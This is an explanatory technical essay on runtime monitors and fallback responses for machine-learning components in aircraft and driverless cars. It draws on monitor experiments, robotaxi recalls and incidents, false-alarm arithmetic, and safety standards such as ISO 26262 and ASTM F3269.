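*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Guérin and colleagues showed in 2023 that unusual inputs are at best a rough stand-in for errors. Guérin's group proposed monitoring the *model scope* instead, the set of inputs on which a particular network gives acceptable answers. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes. Nobody can draw the boundary of a scope exactly, because that would require the right answer for every possible input.

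Classifiers make errors on ordinary images often enough to matter. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, misclassified about 9% of images from the same source as its training data.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 images are unusual, and that the network gets 30 of those wrong, along with 45 of the 900 ordinary images. A perfect detector of unusual images would reject all 100, which removes 30 of the 75 errors but also throws away 70 correct answers. The other 45 errors would get through, and no improvement to the detector could stop them, because they are on ordinary images.

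### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared monitors on a camera system that finds the runway during landing so that the aircraft can work out its position. They trained a small version of YOLOv5, a standard object detector, on synthetic images made with Google Earth. Before training, they removed the 36% of the public training images that fell outside the system's intended flight conditions. That left 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation.

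They then added three monitors:

- A *flight-condition monitor* checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees. It uses satellite navigation and motion sensors instead of the image.
- An *image-property monitor* measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
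- An *internal-value monitor* looks at the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. During development, it groups the values that accompanied correct detections and draws a box around each group. In operation, it rejects a detection whose values lie outside all the boxes.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place or drew a box that matched the true outline too loosely. By this strict standard, the detector got 20% of the images wrong. Dario and colleagues give the monitors' results as shares of all images. As shares of the wrong and the correct images, they look like this:

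| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because a monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors. On this test, the flight-condition and image-property monitors did barely better than random rejection, and with only about 450 errors, the small differences could be due to chance. Only the internal-value monitor clearly separated wrong answers from right ones. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors.

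The monitors' misses were close to independent. 52% of the errors got past all three, compared with the 49% expected if the misses had been fully independent. Dario and colleagues rightly conclude that the monitors complement one another, but independence helps little when each monitor misses about 80% of the errors. It would take 31 independent monitors of that quality to let through only 1 error in 1,000. Even if each rejected just 8% of the correct images, together they would accept only about 7% of them.

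In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same images with noise, fog, blur or excess brightness, at three levels of severity. The flight-condition monitor could not detect the damage because the aircraft's recorded position didn't change. The other two monitors behaved very differently. In each pair below, the first number is the share of wrong images that the monitor rejected, and the second is the share of correct images that it rejected.

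| Damage to the image | Images the detector gets wrong | Image-property monitor | Internal-value monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |
| Slight fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

With slight noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, and the image-property monitor rejected nearly all of them. The monitor correctly flagged the images as unusual, but this barely helped to identify which answers were wrong. Rejecting noisy images can still be good policy if noise is rare, since an aircraft that stops relying on a noisy camera avoids all the errors the noise causes. Frosted blur is more worrying, because it nearly doubled the detector's error rate and both monitors missed most of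 the errors.

The internal-value monitor had the reverse problem with strong noise, rejecting 46% of the correct images and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the values behind each runway the detector reports, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway. Dario and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the monitor's weak results, which is that it depends on a network that the damage also affects. Their figures support this for noise, but with most other kinds of damage the monitor still caught about a fifth or more of the errors, much as it did on undamaged images.

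The monitors were deliberately simple, and the test evaluated each synthetic image separately, whereas a landing aircraft records many images of the same runway. More elaborate monitors may do better. Dario and colleagues consider the number of correct images lost too high for safety-critical use.

The lidar detector in Perception Simplex did far better at its own task, at least in clear weather. It only had to find solid objects, which is easier than judging whether another system's output is correct, and it took its own measurements instead of examining the network's.

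### What Waymo has disclosed about its validation layer

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a separate, AI-based validation layer in these cars checks every trajectory that the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Traffic laws cover many dangers that a distance check leaves out, such as running a red light at an empty junction. As described, this supervisor is therefore less likely than Perception Simplex to miss a danger for lack of a rule.

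Waymo's supervisory layer is also harder to verify because, according to the company, it incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The Simplex argument depends on a supervisor that engineers can check more easily than the component it supervises, and a learned supervisor may not meet that condition.

Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but the layer seems to receive at least some information from the model whose trajectories it checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's main driving model. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects, and another interprets rare scenes with the help of Google's Gemini. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's trajectories and also "signals for trajectory validation". The software on board has a similar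 structure. If the information passed to the validation layer includes the positions of traffic cones, a cone that the model misses would be missing from the check as well.

Waymo doesn't specify what the signals contain or whether the layer has any perception of its own, so how independent the layer is remains unknown. NVIDIA's description of its "independent safety checks" omits similar details.

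### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the first events. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger who rode through a construction zone in May recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up.

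Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It attributed the May events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, but entering a recognised zone to avoid another hazard is a planning problem, which better sensors would not fix.

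The remedy addressed both causes. New software improved the car's recognition of construction zones and its response to emergency vehicles in them, gave the zones more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Outside the car, Waymo got better at identifying planned closures and let its remote staff give more help to a car that entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

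The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the documents for recall 26E086 cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

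Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, its second such pause of the year according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It filed the new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent one.

Waymo does not mention the validation layer in its filing for the first recall, and the causes it gives concern the driving system as a whole. The layer may not have had the information that the lanes were closed, or it may have had no rule against entering them. It may also have had both and assessed the scene incorrectly, or rejected a trajectory when the driving software had no better one. Each possibility would require a different repair. The recall documents show only that the complete system, including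 the layer, let cars enter closed lanes at least 24 times.

Those 24 events don't give a miss rate either, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars correctly avoided. They do show how failures cluster when every car runs similar software. Half fell on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If one car fails to recognise a closure, the next may miss it too, so sending more cars past it doesn't provide independent chances of recognising it.

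### A moving roadblock and a hidden officer

The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass police running a *traffic break* on Interstate 280. Hogan describes traffic breaks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, drawing on his own driving in California. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties. No sign or lane marking indicates a traffic break. Hogan didn't know what one was when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

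A supervisor that checks distances would find open road beside the patrol car and enough room to stop. Engineers can easily forget to write a rule for this kind of situation. But a missing rule may not explain the whole incident. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder, where passing is normally illegal, so a check against ordinary traffic laws might have been expected to reject that path even without a rule for traffic breaks.

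A car may not follow a rule even when it has one. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they were passing these buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

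Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the most detailed account of the filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms the outline, including that the car followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer. Waymo rolled out an update between mid-September and 6 November.

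Here the two kinds of blind spot seem to have combined. The officer was out of view, and the other vehicle probably was too, so a collision check at that moment might have found nothing wrong. But the car had already recognised the order to stop. What it apparently lacked was a rule that the order remained in force. Such a rule is easy to state in the temporal logic that NASA's runway monitor uses:

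if there has been no release since the stop signal, then speed = 0.

A supervisor with this rule would need to remember the officer's signal, but wouldn't need to keep the officer in view. It would still depend on perception to recognise the signal. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, to understand officers' gestures. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control. The supervisor would also have to recognise when the officer releases the car. If the officer left without waving the car on, a car that followed the rule strictly would stay at the junction indefinitely.

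## What the system can safely do after an alarm

If an officer stops a car at a junction and leaves without waving it on, the car may have recognised the order correctly but still block traffic by staying there. Detection helps only if the system has a safer action available and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have paid more attention to detection than to the response. Ferreira and colleagues point out that in most studies of monitors for learned components, the alarm is only a flag, and researchers don't investigate what the system should do next.

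The table compares the main responses for a car at 50 km/h in a city and at 108 km/h on a motorway. The times for slowing and stopping are calculated from the braking rates, and the other times are rough illustrations.

| Response | City | Motorway | Hazard it creates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch to another controller | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | The other controller may depend on the same faulty information |
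| Slow down by a third, at 3 m/s² | 1.6 s | 3.3 s | The car keeps moving towards the danger |
| Stop in the lane, at 7 m/s² | 2 s | 4.3 s | Someone may hit the car from behind, and it blocks the road |
| Hand over to a person in the car | 3 s if alert, 10 s or more if not | The same | Nobody may be properly in control in the meantime |
| Pull over | 10 s or more | 20 s or more | The car crosses other lanes, perhaps with faulty perception |
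| Restrict where and when cars operate | Minutes to days | Minutes to days | None on the road, but people lose the service |

When the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the brakes must engage within 1.2 seconds. Even an alert person who takes over in 3 seconds is too slow, because the car travels 42 metres in that time. Only an immediate switch to a controller that brakes hard is fast enough.

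Switching to a simple backup controller is the most common response in the research, but it is hard to apply to perception. Ferreira and colleagues note that designers can rarely build a simple controller that works without learned perception. Systems that depend on cameras therefore usually fall back on a human driver or an emergency stop. Handing control to a driver is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

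Sometimes the system can get a better answer before it changes course. It can use software to remove haze from an image, take the measurement from a backup sensor, or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. A sharper image doesn't help if the network has no category for the object. The system can also give a less specific answer. If a network can't distinguish whether an object is a car or a truck, it can report a "vehicle", which may be specific enough for planning.

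### Slowing down before a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" for such water.

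The monitor had worked correctly. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, and it gives the sensors more time to measure. But even a slow car can lose control in deep water, so slowing down only helps if the car can still stop before reaching the water and does so if doubt remains.

As an interim remedy, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes the same day to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It later used the same kind of restriction after the closed-lane incidents. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Such restrictions affect many people because Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a spokesperson in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after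 some failed to avoid* (2026).

Stopping for all water would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic, apparently because there was water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

### Stopping in the lane

An emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose an autonomous car is travelling at 14 m/s, and another car follows 14 metres behind at the same speed. The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the autonomous car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 14 metres, which gives the driver behind 28 metres to stop. That driver travels 21 metres before braking and needs another 14 to stop when braking just as hard, so the cars collide. If the autonomous car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it travels 33 metres, and the driver behind has room to stop.

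NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by robotaxis from Zoox, a company owned by Amazon. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have braked too hard out of excessive caution or because it wrongly expected a collision. In one situation that NHTSA (2025) describes, a motorcyclist approaches the car quickly from behind. Braking then makes the danger worse. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles and corrected the software.

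Hard braking can also injure the people inside. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025, based on US workplace-safety data that TechCrunch obtained. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason.

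Zoox drivers described cars that braked for debris that wasn't there. They also described "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts down the autonomous systems completely and the car stops suddenly, so the fallback itself is the hazard. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test cars had driven. The injury records can't show how often the cars braked unnecessarily, because they leave out false stops that hurt nobody.

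Some false stops are not very dangerous. NHTSA spent more than four years investigating "phantom braking" in Teslas using cruise control or other driver assistance. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency closed it because the demonstrated hazard was low and complaints had fallen steeply, and NHTSA required no action from Tesla. But a driverless car has nobody to cancel a false stop by pressing the accelerator, as a Tesla driver can.

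### A hundred cars stopping at once

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Videos showed cars with their hazard lights flashing on major roads and elevated highways as other drivers steered around them. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

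The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, according to AP. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Another told reporters that calls made with the emergency button kept dropping and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

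Police gave the preliminary cause only as a system failure, and Baidu had not commented on it four weeks later, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the failure to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. This explanation is not an official finding, but it fits what witnesses saw. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions.

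If the explanation is right, each car carried out its fallback as designed. When a single car loses its connection, stopping in the lane may be acceptable, because other drivers can go around it and staff can soon reach it. But if a hundred cars stopped at once and ten teams each needed 20 minutes per car, the last passengers would wait more than three hours. Designers who assess the fallback one car at a time will miss this problem, because the cars depend on the same servers and can all lose their connection together.

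China paused new permits for autonomous vehicles after the stoppage. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan and resumed it in three districts in August. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car to use its on-board systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. A car that can still perceive the road could then drive to a safer place before stopping.

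### Pulling over and asking for help

Pulling over clears the lane, but sometimes the car should not move. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and came to a stop. According to Cruise's recall report, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph.

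Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it gets the car and its passengers out of traffic. But the Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and its choice to pull over depended on the same system that had misunderstood the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. The Wuhan cars would have been safer if they had moved off the road, so a supervisor can't rely on one safe state for every alarm. It needs some information about what has gone wrong, from a source that the fault has not affected.

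Asking a person to decide works only if they have enough time to respond. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, requires the driver to be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in 2024 after reports of collisions in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect that the system's performance had degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. At 108 km/h on a motorway, a driver who can see 60 metres into fog has 2 seconds before reaching whatever is at the edge of view, so a warning at that point comes too late.

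Driverless cars request help from remote staff instead. This works when few cars need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled and obstructed traffic. Waymo said that its cars could handle dark traffic lights but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and that many simultaneous requests created a backlog.

### Aircraft that cannot stop

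An aircraft on a taxiway can stop like a car, as in the Collins Aerospace project. In flight, it needs speed to stay up, so its fallback must fly it until it lands. A pilot whose runway-detection system fails during an approach can climb away and try again, but that takes several minutes, uses fuel and requires another way to find the runway.

An aircraft's fallback must also work for much longer than a car's. Suppose a fallback controller fails once in 100,000 hours. A car on a motorway needs it for about 4 seconds, so the chance that it fails during the stop is about 1 in 90 million. Some twin-engine airliners are allowed to fly routes three hours from the nearest suitable airport. Over three hours, the chance of failure is 3 in 100,000, about 2,700 times higher, so a controller that is good enough for the car could be inadequate for the airliner.

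The longer duration also rules out crude fallbacks. A car can brake in a straight line for 4 seconds with little knowledge of its surroundings, but an aircraft that must fly for three more hours needs reliable information about its position, the weather and other traffic. If the alarm concerned the component that provides this information, the fallback needs another source for it.

### Why most alarms can be false

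Even a monitor that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms. If it checks 10 frames a second and raises an alarm on 1% of the frames that are fine, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

Now suppose that 1 frame in 100,000 contains a dangerous error and that the monitor catches 95% of these. In 10 million frames, there are 100 dangerous errors, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real is

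0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)), with *p* = 0.00001,

which is about 1 in 1,050. The rarity of the errors, known as the *base rate*, matters more here than the monitor's ability to catch them. Catching every dangerous error would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

As the learned component improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If developers reduce the component's dangerous errors by a factor of ten and leave the monitor unchanged, only about 1 alarm in 10,500 is real.

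Whether the car should act on such an alarm depends on how much harm the response could do. Suppose 1 hard stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, and half of all dangerous errors would cause a crash if the car ignored the alarm (both numbers are invented). Braking hard for 1,050 alarms would then cause about one collision and prevent half of one on average. The prevented crash might be worse, since it could involve a pedestrian, but the supervisor would still increase the number of collisions.

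Slowing slightly is much less risky than a hard stop. If it causes a collision only once in 100,000 times and prevents half as many crashes as a hard stop, 1,050 responses would cause about 0.01 collisions and prevent 0.25. That would improve safety overall, but few passengers would tolerate braking every ten seconds, however gentle.

### Waiting for more evidence

The system can reduce false responses by acting only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms occur independently in each frame, three in a row have a probability of 0.01³, or 1 in a million. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is one false response about every 28 hours instead of 360 an hour. Waiting for the third alarm delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres. The monitor also becomes less sensitive, because it catches three bad frames in a row only 0.95³, or 86%, of the time.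 Responding to any three alarms in four frames raises this to 98.6%, with a delay of up to 0.3 seconds and a false response about every nine hours.

But successive video frames aren't independent, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. Suppose the 360 in an hour come in 36 bursts of ten. Every burst contains three alarms in a row, so all 36 pass the rule, a thousand times more than the calculation predicted. A longer wait would remove more bursts but use more of the 1.2 seconds available. A second sensor of a different kind can help without a long wait, because a reflection on a wet road that causes a false alarm from a camera may not affect radar.

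Waiting is safe only while the machine stays in its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. A graded response can keep it there. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, a first alarm suggests that a pedestrian is 18 metres ahead, and the monitor needs half a second to confirm it. For simplicity, assume the brakes engage at once.

- If the car holds its speed until the alarm is confirmed, it covers 7 metres and has 11 left. Braking at 7 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 6.5 metres per second, or 23 km/h.
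- If the car brakes gently at 3 m/s² from the first alarm, it covers 6.6 metres and slows to 12.5 metres per second. It then brakes at 7 m/s² and stops about 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

If the alarm was false, the second car has lost about 5 km/h and can speed up again. The driver behind also sees the brake lights half a second earlier. Designers can adjust the first step to the situation, as in dynamic risk management, so that a doubtful reading makes the car brake near a school but not on an empty road.

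### Intervening at the last moment

Acting only when harm is close also improves the base rate. Suppose that in 1 frame out of 1,000, an independent sensor shows an obstacle that the car will soon be unable to avoid. If the monitor considers only those frames, and all the dangerous errors fall in them, then 1 in 100 of the frames it considers contains a dangerous error. With the same monitor as before, about half the alarms are real, and there is about one false alarm every three hours. But the supervisor intervenes late, so its response must be quick and forceful.

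The F-16's ground-collision system waits to pull up until almost the last moment at which a recovery could succeed. Few pilots would deliberately wait that long, so an alarm is likely to be real. Pulling up is also nearly always safer than continuing. The US military introduced the system in 2014 and by 2021 had credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

Much broader evidence supports automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino compared US police crash records for cars with and without collision warnings or automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, while cars that also braked had 50% fewer. The larger reduction suggests that automatic braking prevents many crashes that a warning alone does not, although the cars and drivers in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

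These systems can stay inactive in doubtful cases because a human driver is already steering and braking. A driverless car's supervisor has no such driver to rely on. Emergency braking also depends on detecting the hazard. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but found no clear reduction on unlit roads at night. The brakes work just as well in the dark, so the sensors probably detect the pedestrian too late or not at all.

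## How the safety of a supervised system can be shown

Cicchino could measure the effect of automatic braking because millions of cars already had it and many of them crashed. A new driverless car has no such record, so developers start with an argument built from analysis, tests and proofs, which a regulator or certifier can judge before the car goes into service. Road data comes later, and some companies now have enough to use it as a second kind of evidence.

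### Giving the supervisor the safety duty

The safety argument is easiest to make if it doesn't rely on the learned component. Schneider and colleagues write that systems with learned components typically need a design that takes responsibility for safety away from those components. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 offers a formal way to do this, called *decomposition*. Developers assign one safety requirement to two redundant parts, each of which may then have a lower integrity level than the requirement. A level D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D for one part and ordinary quality management for the other.

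In the city car, the requirement might be to brake for any pedestrian the car would otherwise hit. The developers could assign level D to a lidar supervisor and leave the perception network under quality management. They would still train and test the network carefully, but they wouldn't have to show that it meets level D, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The standard allows this only if each part can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. The first condition is hard to meet here. Perception Simplex could handle braking for a stopped lorry, but its guarantee doesn't cover a person stepping out from between parked cars, so the network would still be responsible for much of the braking. The second condition rules out a supervisor that relies on the network's own camera images, unless the developers can show that no single cause will blind both.

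Developers also have to work out the decomposition separately for each hazard. If either part can apply the brakes, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian only when both parts fail (an AND gate). But either part can cause unnecessary hard braking by itself (an OR gate). If the network causes one false emergency stop in 1,000 hours and the supervisor one in 10,000, the car makes 1.1 in 1,000 hours. A supervisor that can only add braking cannot prevent the network's false stops. Developers could limit the network to gentle braking and let only the supervisor brake hard, but the car would then brake too weakly for pedestrians whom only the network detects.

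Even a correct decomposition addresses only malfunctions, so developers must still show under ISO 21448 that a fault-free supervisor can detect what it needs to.

### Runtime assurance as an aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets requirements for runtime assurance, mainly in drones. ASTM first approved it in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active.

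F3269 defines a *complex function* as one that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices. Examples include a neural network and a car part with a long service history but no aviation paperwork. Designers may use either if they develop the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the software that checks incoming data to the level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

They must also calculate the system's *coverage*:

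coverage = (conditions in which some fallback works) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor works).

Suppose a drone has two fallbacks. It can fly home if its battery is above 30%, or land at once if it is over open ground. Its only monitor needs good satellite reception. Its coverage is then every situation in which reception is good and either the battery is above 30% or the ground below is open. If the battery falls to 20% over a town, the drone has left its coverage, so the designers must make sure this never happens. The formula compares operating conditions, not hazards, so they must also check that the monitor and the fallback available in each situation deal with the same danger.

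F3269 allows the fallback to use only data that have passed certain checks. The checking software can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, or compare a reported position with an independent measurement. These checks help with wrong numbers, but not when a network fails to report an object, because there is no number to check. F3269 also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

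The strongest reason to follow this route is that designers can improve the learned component after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument relies on the other parts. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that they avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component. This is good advice because, if a fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, a component that needs it every week will cause 52 times as many accidents as one that needs it once a year.

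### European guidance that is still in draft

F3269 is voluntary, and regulators decide whether to accept it. In Europe the regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under the paper, an applicant who can't fully explain a network or fully show that its training was sound may cover the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup.

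The monitor and backup can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment. For example, a landing aircraft may use a network to find the runway. If the applicant can't explain why the network sometimes misjudges a wet runway, a monitor and a conventional navigation system may be enough. But the applicant must still analyse what happens when the aircraft follows a wrong runway position. EASA may also require the monitor and backup to be independent of the network.

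EASA says it has applied its early concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover. It is now turning the guidance into general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it links to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

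In June 2026 the agency proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Advanced automation is the category closest to a driverless car, and the one where a fallback can't simply hand over to a pilot. The consultation ran until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the issue as proposed.

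The same conference paper contains a principle for AI tools that aviation organisations use on the ground, and it also fits supervisors well. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may not need qualification. Sha's sorting program works on this principle, but few outputs of a driverless car are as easy to check as a sorted list.

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing ED-324, a more detailed standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, they were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a later target of 31 December 2026. Applicants can already use runtime assurance in Europe, but they have to agree many of the details with the regulator case by case.

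### The German rule and the safety case

VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a rule published by Germany's electrical engineering association, VDE, covers autonomous systems from the first concept to retirement and isn't limited to one industry. VDE modelled the rule's life cycle on the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. It renewed several parts in July 2025. Of these, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (VDE, 2025) deals with the system level, and companion parts set requirements for the whole application and the underlying technology. The part on management dates from 2021. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier edition of the rule in connection with supervisors that monitor a system's normal behaviour and assess its risks. As an application rule, it guides developers and doesn't replace the law for cars or aircraft.

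Standards of this family traditionally contain tables that list suitable measures for each integrity level. Adler and Klaes explain that it would be hard to add a table for neural networks because the existing tables don't state how effective each measure is. Nobody can therefore tell whether a new measure for a network is as good as an old one for ordinary software. They propose using a safety case instead, in which developers must argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular system.

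A safety case also exposes conditions that a table would leave out. Adler and Klaes describe a component that uses an infrared camera to report whether a worker is in an area. The report is reliable only if the worker's body heat is detectable through clothing. The safety case has to include that assumption, and the machine's manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. A supervisor that relied on the camera would need the same restriction. With a dynamic safety case, software could check some such assumptions during operation.

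### Whether a learned supervisor can qualify

F3269 doesn't rule out a neural network as the monitor. A part is "assured" under the standard if there is sufficient evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. Without that evidence, a trained monitor is a second complex function that needs its own supervisor.

A small network with a few numerical inputs, like the motorway network that Cheng and colleagues studied, has the best chance of being shown safe because engineers can prove some of its properties. They have no similar properties to prove for a monitor that evaluates camera images. Schneider and colleagues accept supervising layers that contain AI but rely mainly on a conventional layer underneath.

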